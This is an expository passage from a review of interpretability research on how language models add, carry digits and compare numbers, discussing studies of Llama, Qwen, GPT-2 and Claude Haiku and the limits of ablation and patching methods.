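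In arithmetic, the evidence that partial answers add directly comes mainly from the components' outputs. Many heuristic neurons in Llama raise the scores of answers that fit their rule, and Haiku's "_6 + _9" features directly raise the scores of numbers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues describe the size and last-digit signals as interfering constructively, as waves do when their peaks coincide.

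The best evidence for joint features is the parallelogram constraint, which requires some component to respond to 36 and 59 together. The last step doesn't require a joint feature, because adding the scores for "near 92" and "ends in 5" would be enough to select 95. Haiku has a joint feature for this step as well, and suppressing it made the answer less precise. The model appears to use both methods at once.

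A component may suppress wrong answers by lowering their scores, which is the same as adding negative numbers to them. Subtracting four points from the score of every number that does not end in 5 would affect the choice between numbers in the same way as adding four points to every number that does. A component may also suppress another component by stopping it from acting, which would not fit the simple sum.

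There is little direct evidence for that second kind of suppression in arithmetic. This may partly reflect the methods, since attribution graphs normally include only active features, so a feature that would have favoured 85 but was switched off would not appear. Ameisen and colleagues found this kind of suppression in Haiku for another behaviour, in which features for familiar names suppress features that represent being unable to answer.

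### Why wrong answers win

Nikankin and colleagues considered two reasons why a bag of heuristics might give a wrong answer. Too few neurons might match the problem, or enough neurons might match but support the right number too weakly. To compare these explanations, they randomly chose 50 problems that Llama-3-8B answered correctly and 50 that it answered incorrectly.

The problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The researchers then multiplied each neuron's activation by the score its output vector gives to the right answer, and added up the results to get the total support for that answer. Total support was slightly higher for the problems the model got right. They conclude that weak support is the main reason for failure.

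The evidence for this is weak because the difference and the sample were both small. The two groups might also differ in other ways, such as the size of the numbers. The total counts only direct contributions, so it largely misses the effect of neurons that supply information to later layers.

A more basic difficulty is that support for the right number matters only relative to support for the other candidates. In the invented example, the score for 95 rises from 3.5 points when *s* is 3 to 3.82 when *s* is 5, but its probability falls from 76 to 57 per cent because the score for 85 rises more. A better test would measure the gap in score between the right answer and the wrong one the model chose.

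Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) propose in *Failure by Interference* that models often make mistakes because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. They mainly tested whether models could close the right number of brackets in a line of code. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b favoured the right answer almost every time, while the whole model was right 96 per cent of the time.

They then tried to correct arithmetic errors by strengthening reliable heads. They ranked heads by how often each gave a high score to the right answer, and multiplied the output of the top 30 by a factor of between 1.1 and 2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after:

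| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 17.5 | 19.7 → 23.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25.4 → 31.7 | 0.0 → 2.5 | 14.4 → 34.7 | 19.9 → 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.3 → 84.3 | 87.9 → 88.0 | 74.1 → 80.1 | 78.2 → 79.9 |

Strengthening heads improved Pythia's multiplication, so the heads must already have carried enough information to correct some of its wrong answers. It is less certain that other components were outweighing that information. Strengthening a head also strengthens what it passes to later MLPs, so the gain may have come from clearer inputs to the calculation. In Llama-3-8B, addition and subtraction hardly improved, which suggests that most of the remaining errors there have some other cause.

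*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a model can contain information about the correct answer even when it outputs a wrong one. Classifiers trained for the study could read the correct digit from the last layer of Qwen3-4B even when the model wrote a different one, usually because of a carry error.

### What ablation can miss

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) distinguishes complementary, redundant and opposing contributions. It treats the two pathways for 36 + 59 as complementary because each supplies a constraint that the other lacks. Contributions within a pathway overlap more, since several rules about a sum's size can support the same answer.

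A component may also appear to have a backup when it doesn't. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another layer's effect increased. The second layer seems to react to the damage, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a different explanation.

Suppose one component adds six points to the right answer's score, and a later component responds to that signal by subtracting two, for a net gain of four. If the first component is removed, the later one has no signal to respond to and subtracts nothing, so the score falls by four points instead of six. The later component is following the same rule as before, although it appears to have compensated for the loss.

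Ahmad and colleagues studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. They gradually varied the signal from one or two central neurons and measured how much certain later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81 components, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. If a component were a backup that switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. The researchers did not test arithmetic, and the proportions may not apply elsewhere because they had picked components whose outputs favoured or disfavoured words about truth.

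Their work also shows why the method of ablation matters. They put every replacement value *v* for a neuron on one scale:

dose = 2 × (average of *x* and *y* − *v*) ÷ (*y* − *x*)

Here *x* is the neuron's activation on the current prompt, and *y* is its activation on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 replaces *x* with *y*. Suppose an arithmetic neuron has an activation of 6 on sums ending in 5 and an activation of 4 on sums ending in 6. Replacing its activation with the average, 5, gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −5, which is far outside the range that normally occurs in the model.

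In a separate experiment, Yavuz found that the choice of replacement values changed the conclusion in one case. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions had almost no effect either. Their activity hardly varied between questions, so the model depended on the signal but did not use these neurons to distinguish one capital from another.

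Some of the evidence on arithmetic neurons is open to the same doubt. Du and colleagues brought Llama-3-8B's addition accuracy close to zero by zeroing 320 neurons, but part of that damage could come from losing a signal common to all sums. Their comparison with random neurons does not rule this out. Their edits to the last digit are better evidence that the neurons carry specific information, because the edits moved the answer to a chosen digit. Nikankin and colleagues also zeroed neurons, but compared problems that fit the removed rule with problems that did not. Losing a common signal should harm both kinds of problem, so the difference between them is more informative than the 29-point fall alone.

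Redundancy also makes it risky to call any one group of neurons *the* mechanism. In Yavuz's questions about linked facts, two groups with no neurons in common could often each change the answer. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model's lead was small, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the results, but the pattern is what we would expect if the neurons' contributions simply add up. If 12 neurons each contribute one point and the right answer leads by two and a half, removing any three of them reverses the result.

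For arithmetic, Naganna and colleagues reduced this problem by also removing the shared neurons they had found to be sufficient within the late MLPs. These neurons were also necessary there, so the other neurons in those MLPs do not seem to contain a complete backup. A much smaller set might be sufficient without being necessary.

A circuit can have high faithfulness and still contain more than one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit found from addition alone, and 0.70 on the box questions. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit found from the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. The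 mixed circuit had combined parts of both.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits made of different components can be functionally interchangeable. Two studies of addition could therefore identify different neurons in the same model without disagreeing about how it adds.

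## How do models handle separate digits and carries?

Mistral-7B, Gemma and Qwen3 write each digit as a separate token, and models with three-digit tokens need several tokens for a long number. Both kinds of model therefore have to account for carries from columns they have not yet written.

### Why the first digit is hard

Column addition follows two rules:

digit = last digit of (column sum + carry in)

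carry out = (column sum + carry in) ÷ 10, rounded down

In 147 + 255, the ones column gives 7 + 5 = 12 and carries 1. The tens column gives 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 and carries another 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the answer is 402. A model that writes from left to right has to produce the 4 first, even though it depends on the carry from the ones column.

Most sums of two numbers are easier, because a carry from the right affects whether a column produces its own carry only when that column's digits add up to exactly 9. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever happens in the ones column.

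*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that writing the ones digit first would remove the difficulty. Suppose a column's digits sum to 9. If the model has already written 0 there, the column must have received a carry, and if it has written 9, there was no carry. The neighbouring column is then enough to determine the next carry, however long the chain of carries.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models predict carries by looking only one column ahead. A model would predict a carry if the next column sums to 10 or more, predict none if it sums to 8 or less, and guess if it sums to 9. In tests on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the first digit of the answer was unreliable mainly when the tens digits summed to 9, both with a carry from the ones column (246 + 155) and without one (256 + 142). Classifiers trained on the models' activity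 as the models wrote the first digit could barely identify the ones digit of the answer, with accuracy below 24 per cent compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Llama-3-8B can write any sum below 1,000 as one token, but it needs two tokens for a six-digit answer. In sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits add to 9, so a carry from the tens column continues into the thousands column. Accuracy dropped sharply on the thousands digit, which is the last digit of the first token. The model therefore seems to look only one digit ahead for carries, not a whole token ahead.

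Baeumel and colleagues calculate that their heuristic should get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4 per cent of the time, and the two models scored between 94.6 and 98.0 per cent. The prediction should be about 95 per cent, because they assumed that all 19 possible sums of two digits are equally likely, when 10 of the 100 possible pairs sum to 9. Gemma scored 97.1 per cent without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0 per cent with one, so it probably does better than guessing when the next column sums to 9.

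Larger models have made similar mistakes on longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several models from 2024 and 2025 on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits each. They looked for "close carry" errors, in which the first wrong digit is either one too high when the column to its right totals 9, or one too low when that column totals 10. These made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three.

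If a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with 15 close carries. It often predicted quite well how many a language model would get right before its first error, but several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

### A small transformer with a separate stream for each digit

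A transformer trained only on addition can work on several digits in parallel. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, analysed a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers. During training, the error on each digit of the answer fell along its own curve, which suggested that the model learned the digits partly independently.

For a digit in the middle of the answer, such as the thousands digit, three attention heads each supply one piece of information:

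| Column | What the head supplies | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | The last digit of the column sum | 10 |
| Hundreds | Whether the digits sum to 8 or less, exactly 9, or 10 or more | 3 |
| Tens | Whether the digits produce a carry | 2 |

The MLP then has to turn each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations into the right digit. On questions that needed no carry, switching off the head for the column sum raised the model's loss (its prediction error) from 0.05 to 3.7, while switching off either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez believe the MLP memorises the 60 combinations, but they did not confirm this by experiment.

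The model can follow a carry through one column that sums to 9, as in 45 + 55 = 100. It becomes unreliable when the carry crosses two or more such columns, as in 445 + 555 = 1,000.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) later trained 46 small models, most with more layers, and added many long carry chains to the training data. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. These accurate models appear to label each pair of digits "carry", "no carry" or, if the pair sums to 9, "uncertain". An uncertain column takes the label of the column to its right. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens columns are uncertain, but the ones column carries, so all three columns carry.

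Quirke and colleagues also moved the internal carry signal gradually from "no carry" to "carry" in several models. The answer digit changed abruptly at one point, so these models treat a carry as either present or absent. Transformers can learn exact carries, but the researchers don't claim that large language models do.

### Digit circuits in general language models

Levy and Geva found that classifiers can recover a number's separate digits from a language model's activity, even when the whole number is one token. *Modular Arithmetic*, led by Baeumel, tests whether models also calculate with separate digits. It covers Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Olmo 2 7B, which can write a three-digit answer as one token, and Gemma 2 9B, which cannot.

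The team recorded neuron activations on 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, none of which needed a carry or a borrow. For each neuron and each digit position, they calculated a Fisher score, which is high if the neuron's activation differs a lot between digit pairs, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3, but varies little among sums that share a pair. Neurons that scored above a chosen threshold formed the circuit for that position.

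The team tested the circuits with activation patching. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying only the ones-digit circuit from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 573. The table shows how often such a swap produced exactly the intended answer in 200 pairs of additions:

| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
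| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are far higher than chance, but they come from the threshold that worked best for each circuit. The circuits also don't fully separate the digits. When the team swapped the ones-digit circuit in Llama-3-8B, the probability of the intended answer rose by 31 percentage points, but the probability of an answer with both the ones and tens digits from the other sum also rose, by 11 points.

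In Llama-3-8B, the circuits together contained about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in an average layer, compared with about 1.5 per cent of late-layer neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' circuit. A neuron with a high Fisher score distinguishes digit pairs, but the model may not need it.

The results differed for Gemma 2 9B, as expected for a model that writes one digit at a time. As it computed the hundreds digit, most neurons in the later layers belonged to the hundreds circuit. A tens circuit was large for about four layers and then shrank, and there was no ones circuit. This pattern is consistent with the model looking ahead one digit.

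*Modular Arithmetic* tentatively suggests that heuristic neurons are fragments of these circuits. If so, each neuron's rule should match its circuit's digit. In Llama-3-8B, a neuron that responds to even results belongs to the ones circuit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds circuit. The proposal also accounts well for remainders on division by 2, 5 or 10, but less well for the neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180, which depends on two digits at once, and for the multiplication neuron that responds to multiples of 13.

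*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the digits are fully independent. Yan looked for directions in Llama-3-8B's residual stream that represent single digits of the answer. Replacing the direction for a tens digit of 2 with the one for 5 should turn 423 into 453, and such edits often worked. But directions learned from sums with a particular hundreds digit usually failed on sums with a different one, unless Yan first rotated them to suit the new digit. The model seems to represent each digit in a form that depends on the digit to its left.

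Baeumel's team tested whether the circuits also handle carries by copying the ones circuit from 347 + 415, where the ones column carries, into 347 + 231. If the circuit included the carry, the answer would change from 578 to 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the copied circuit changed the last digit mostly without adding the carry. Another part of the model probably works out carries.

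*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that classifiers could detect carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct increasingly well from about layer 14, and almost perfectly by layer 19. They could not reliably read the separate digits of the answer until about layer 28. This order would make sense if the model used the carries to work out the digits, but the classifiers show only that the information is present.

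### A carry that comes in degrees

Wen and colleagues studied the carry in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and stopped each answer at the first mistake, so that one wrong digit could not cause another. At the fifth digit of the answer, classifiers identified the last digit of the column sum from the final layer with 98.6 per cent accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8 per cent.

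Wen and colleagues propose that the model does not represent the carry simply as 0, 1 or 2. It estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down:

potential = (sum of next column to the right ÷ 10) + (sum of the one after ÷ 100) + …

For 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, this gives:

| Column | Column sum | Carry potential | Carry in | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 | 1 | 6 |
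| Tens | 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 | 1.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ones | 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The potential is the total of everything to the right of the current column, measured in that column's units. Here 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, which is 1.51 hundreds.

If the model's estimate is slightly off, the error matters only near a whole number. An estimate of 1.45 or 1.58 still rounds down to 1, but a true potential of 1.02 becomes a carry of 0 if the estimate is 0.99. Wen and colleagues treat the error as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, which gives:

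probability of a wrong carry = Q(*d* ÷ σ) + Q((1 − *d*) ÷ σ)

Here *d* is the part of the potential after the decimal point, and Q(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The best-fitting σ for Qwen3-4B was about 0.05. With this σ, a potential of 1.51 is almost ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number, so the carry should practically never be wrong. A potential of 1.1 should give a wrong carry about 2 per cent of the time, and a potential of 1.02 about 34 per cent of the time.

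The observed errors followed this pattern fairly well (R² = 0.80), with peaks near whole numbers and very few errors halfway between them. The account also explains why about 93 per cent of the errors were off by one, because a carry that is one too high or too low changes the digit by one. σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and to 0.25 with five. At 0.25, even a potential of exactly 1.5 should give a wrong carry nearly 5 per cent of the time.

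Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT showed similar peaks, although the first and last digits of an answer followed a different pattern. "Noise" is a slightly misleading name for these errors, because the researchers always took the model's most likely digit, so the same sum should produce the same mistake each time. They inferred σ from the mistakes rather than measuring it inside the model.

The carry potential links the findings on lookahead and close carries. In a sum of two numbers, a column that totals 9, including any incoming carry, gives the next column a potential from 0.90 to just under 1. A total of 10 gives a potential from 1.00 to just under 1.10. A close carry therefore has a potential within about a tenth of the threshold of 1. For 147 + 255, the potential into the hundreds is 1.02.

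The two explanations still make different predictions. In 151 + 250, the tens digits sum to 10, so a model that looks one column ahead should always predict the carry. But the potential is 1.01, so a model with a noisy estimate should often miss it. In 140 + 250, the tens digits sum to 9, so looking one column ahead isn't enough to determine whether there is a carry. The potential is 0.90, so a model with a noisy estimate should rarely get this sum's carry wrong if σ is 0.05 or less. Comparing many sums of these two types would show which explanation fits better.

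Wen and colleagues also changed the carry directly by pushing the final-layer activity along the line between sums that produce a 4 with a carry of 1 and sums that produce a 5 with a carry of 2. A correct 5 with a potential of 2.36 needed a push of about 0.5 to become a 4, while an incorrect 5 with a potential of 1.96 needed only about 0.1, as expected if the carry is graded. However, the final layer mainly groups its activity by the digit the model is about to write, so the push also ran from "4" towards "5". The experiment therefore does not show that earlier layers compute a graded carry.

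In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a small six-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, where a carry can be as large as 30. The model represented the carries in order around a ring. For one middle column, copying the activity at a single position after the fifth layer from one problem into another changed the digit to match the first problem's carry in 84 per cent of cases. Here too, the remaining mistakes were almost always off by one. Satariyan and colleagues note that the copied activity might have contained the column total instead of the carry, and that an off-by-one error could also come from misreading a digit's position on a circle.

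### Correcting digits from the model's own activity

If a program can read the column sum and the carry potential from the model's activity, it can check each digit as the model writes it. Wen and colleagues trained a small network for each quantity to read it from the final layer of Qwen3-4B. Their program accepts a digit if it equals the column sum plus any carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential, and replaces it otherwise.

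In the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the digits sum to 5. If the estimated potential is 1.51, only a carry of 1 is plausible, so the program would change a 7 to a 6. If the estimate were 1.95, carries of 1 and 2 would both be plausible, and the program would keep the 7.

The method raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1 to 32.4 per cent. With no tolerance around the estimate, the share of fully correct answers fell to 23.2 per cent because the program changed too many digits that were already right.

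These gains support the theory only modestly, because replacing the model's digits with those from a network trained to predict the right digit worked almost as well, with 89.1 per cent of digits correct, and did slightly better on Qwen3-8B. A more informative test, on Qwen3-4B, used estimates of both the column sum and the carry, with no tolerance, and got 86.7 per cent of digits correct. Supplying the true column sum raised this to 90.5 per cent, while supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0 per cent, so most of the remaining errors came from the carry.

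### Exact digits and rough sizes

Qwen's column sum and carry potential resemble the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both models, one signal gives an exact digit without its full context, and the other gives a rough size. Both signals are necessary because a column sum of 5 could lead to a 5, 6 or 7, and a carry of 1 could lead to any digit.

The digit circuits in Llama may also fit this division. The main swapping experiments avoided carries, so it is hard to tell from them whether a circuit adds the hundreds digits or estimates the size of the whole sum. For example, if a swap gives the model a rough size of 773 but leaves the exact ending 78 in place, the nearest number with that ending is 778, which is also what swapping the hundreds digit alone would give.

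The two models differ in whether the exact signal can correct the approximate one. Haiku's rough estimate covers the whole sum, so the exact last digit can correct an error of almost 5. Qwen's potential covers only the columns to the right, and the exact column sum can't correct it because it contains no information about those columns. When the potential is near a whole number, even a tiny error can change the carry.

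Knowing the exact digit to the right would also protect a model like Qwen from carry errors. The tens digits of 147 and 255 sum to 9, so when the model writes the 4 in 402, knowing that the next digit is 0 would show that a 1 carries into the hundreds. Haiku can use the 5 in 95 in this way because it produces both digits together. For a number that spans several tokens, this may work only within each token, which could be one reason why Claude Opus 4.1, a later Claude model, still made close carry errors on long sums.

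## How do models decide which of two numbers is larger?

Comparing 36 with 59 looks easier than adding them, and in one respect it is easier for a network too. A single unit that receives separate information about two numbers cannot detect every sum ending in 5, but it can detect that *x* is larger than *y*:

T(*x*, *y*) = size(*x*) − size(*y*)

The unit fires whenever T is above zero. This works for any measure of size that grows with the number, so the model doesn't need a lookup step.

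It is unclear whether language models compare numbers by a simple method, because the evidence on comparison is much weaker than on addition. Several groups have traced addition in many models, changed single digits of the answer, and replaced a model's representation of a number with a formula. The most detailed account of comparison covers only one small model from 2019 and one kind of sentence.

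### The year a war ended

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits most years into two tokens, so it has to supply the last two digits, and anything from 33 to 99 would make sense. They scored the model like this:

probability difference = total probability of later years − total probability of the start year and earlier years

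The average over 10,000 sentences was 81.7 per cent. Probability rose sharply just after the start year and dropped 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because GPT-2 had learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible. This method changes what one component passes to a chosen later component without changing its other effects. They took the replacement activity from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which makes many wrong answers more likely.

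The resulting circuit contains seven attention heads and the last four MLPs. At the end of the sentence, the heads attend to the start year and raise that year's logit. For a war that began in 1732 they favour 32, which is not a valid answer, so they seem to pass on the number without comparing it with anything.

The MLPs compare the numbers. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of all years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 of those years. MLP 8 acts mostly through later MLPs. Patching its effect on them reduced performance by 39 per cent, while patching its direct effect on the scores reduced it by only 14 per cent. For MLP 10, the corresponding reductions were 16 and 56 per cent.

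Hanna and colleagues then tested the whole circuit by giving its connections the real start year and everything else 01. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, about nine-tenths of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, the difference fell to −36.6 per cent, so the model favoured years that were too early.

Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 hardly mattered, and none could make the comparison alone, because a neuron can only add more or less of its fixed output vector. Moving the cutoff from 32 to 45 when the start year changes takes several neurons. Suppose one neuron fires for start years from 20 onwards and adds a point to every year after 20, and two others do the same for 40 and 60. If a war began in 1745, the first two neurons fire, so years after 40 get two points, years from 21 to 40 get one, and earlier years get none. The years 41 to 45 are still wrongly favoured,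 but neurons with cutoffs in between would correct that. In GPT-2, the outputs of the ten most important neurons added up to a rough version of "later than the start year", and including more neurons made the cutoff sharper.

The circuit also recovered 88.9 per cent of performance on sentences about price ranges, such as "from $1732 to $17", where GPT-2 has to supply the last two digits. But GPT-2 used the same circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be *earlier*. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 repeated 32.

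These failures suggest that GPT-2 did not learn a general idea of order. The activity entering the MLPs does represent the start years in order, but removing the directions that hold this order made little difference. Hanna and colleagues describe the mechanism as somewhere between memorisation and generalisation, and accept that the MLPs might just look up which years are later.

### The same task with a transcoder

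Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies cross-layer transcoders, the method behind the graph of 36 + 59, to this task. The researchers made an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They then measured how influential features in the graph affected the score of each possible end year when the start year varied. These are some of the features they selected:

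| Start years that activate the feature | End years it favours |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | After about 12, and especially after 60 |
| 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Small numbers |
| Odd years | Even numbers |
| Some years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 |

Some of these features resemble the neurons that Hanna and colleagues found, but as a group they are less orderly. The feature in the first row would support 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Others cover such a narrow range that they look like entries in a lookup table, and the one for small numbers partly works against the right answer. The feature for even numbers also fires in ordinary text before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons".

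This may partly result from the method. Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, so features specific to 1711 were more likely to appear than in the work of Hanna and colleagues, who combined results from many start years. Goodfire also measured each feature's contribution to the scores but did not remove any features from GPT-2 to see whether the answer changed. The analysis supports the idea that many partial preferences add up, but it is weak evidence that GPT-2 compares years through special cases.

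### Yes or no?

Larger models can compare two numbers when asked directly. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six were right at least 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then copied the models' internal activity between pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the numbers.

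In Qwen2.5-3B, copying one attention head in layer 24 moved the model's preference 37 per cent of the way towards the other answer, and copying a second head in that layer moved it 20 per cent. No other head moved it more than 8 per cent. When the researchers plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most, "yes" and "no" prompts overlapped before layer 24 and separated after it. The other Qwen models showed a similar pattern. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, however, the prompts separated before the layers with the most influential heads, so those heads were probably passing on a comparison the model had already made.

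Bhardia and colleagues conclude that models can be equally accurate while comparing numbers in different ways. That may well be true, but the contrast between the model families is less clear than they suggest. A two-dimensional plot can easily miss a comparison that is present in other directions, so Qwen may also compare the numbers earlier. They describe Llama's influential heads as less distinct than Qwen's, but in their results Llama's top head had 2.6 times the effect of the next, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B.

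### How an attention head can compare two quantities

Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the clearest explanation of how an attention head might compare two numbers. To keep lines to a fixed width, the model has to compare the number of characters in the current line, *i*, with the width of earlier lines, *k*.

An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. Here one list comes from the current token, which carries *i*, and the other comes from an earlier line break, which carries *k*. Suppose that both quantities were angles on one circle and that the head turned one of them by a fixed angle *d*. The score would be:

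score = cos(angle of *k* − angle of *i* − *d*)

The head's score is highest when the line width *k* exceeds the character count *i* by a certain amount, whatever the width. For example, 35 characters in a line of 40 would get the same score as 75 in a line of 80. If the model instead stored each count as a position on a straight line, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing with both.

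Haiku's counts lie on a more twisted curve, which needs about six dimensions, but its "boundary heads" work in much the same way. They rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, then attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

A single boundary head would not be precise enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their summed outputs distinguish all the distances that matter.

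The model then has to decide whether the next word fits. It represents the space left and the length of the word along nearly perpendicular directions, so subtracting one from the other is enough, as in the formula for T. When Gurnee and colleagues changed Haiku's internal estimate of the space left before the word "aluminum", they could change whether it predicted a line break. This is good causal evidence, but Haiku had counted these quantities itself, and it may compare written numbers such as 36 and 59 differently.

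### Separate digits or overall size?

A model could compare written numbers by their digits or by their overall size. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent each digit separately. They tested Llama-3-8B on pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit:

| Digit that differs | Example | Correct answers |
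|---|---|---|
| Ones | 121 or 127 | 94% |
| Tens | 121 or 171 | 97% |
| Hundreds | 121 or 721 | 92% |

The model made the most mistakes when the hundreds digits differed. If it were comparing two noisy estimates of size, it should have made most of them on numbers that are close together.

Levy and Geva then trained classifiers to read each digit from its own circle in the model's activity. For 375, one circle should indicate 3, another 7 and another 5. The classifiers got every digit right for 91 per cent of numbers in Llama-3-8B and 92 per cent in Mistral-7B. A classifier that read the entire number from one large circle was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

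Researchers tested whether Llama uses these circles by rotating one digit half a turn, which should add or subtract 5 from that digit. Rotating the tens digit in "375 + 0 =", for example, should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. The encoded digits therefore affect what the model writes, but because the experiment used addition, it does not show that the model compares numbers digit by digit.

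Other studies have found that models represent the size of numbers on a graded scale. *Number Representations in LLMs* reports that this scale is compressed, like a logarithmic one, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports a linear encoding, but its classifiers predicted the logarithm of each number, so both results could describe the same representation.

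*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the representations of 26 numbers in the later layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These distances matched the differences between the numbers' logarithms (a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96) much better than the ordinary differences (0.51 to 0.69). Cacioli argues that size matters more than digit structure, but the test measured digit structure only by how many digits a number has. The numbers were also mostly single digits or round numbers such as 200 and 700, so the test was unlikely to detect separate circular representations of the tens and ones digits.

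The evidence that models use this representation of size is also modest. Cacioli shifted Llama's activity along a "size" direction while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random direction. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had almost no effect.

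The two kinds of representation can exist together. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate how similar pairs of numbers were. They compared the ratings with edit distance, which counts the characters that need to change, and with a relative distance in size:

relative distance = 1 − (smaller number ÷ larger number)

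Together, the two measures explained about 73 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Relative distance alone explained 61 per cent, and edit distance alone 21 per cent.

The mixture can lead to wrong decisions. In one test, a model needed a solution with a concentration of 785 parts per million and had to choose the closer of two test tubes:

| | 685 | 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance from 785 | 1 | 2 |
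| Relative distance from 785 | 0.127 | 0.008 |

The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. On three-digit problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did. With five-digit numbers, Llama's error rate rose to 47 per cent.

Models therefore seem to represent both a number's digits and its size, much as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J combines circles with a linear component. It is less clear which of the two matters when a model picks the larger number. Pairs such as 299 and 301 could help settle this. They are nearly equal in size, so a model that relies on size should make more mistakes on them, while a model that compares digits needs only the first digit of each.

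### When the answer doesn't match the information inside

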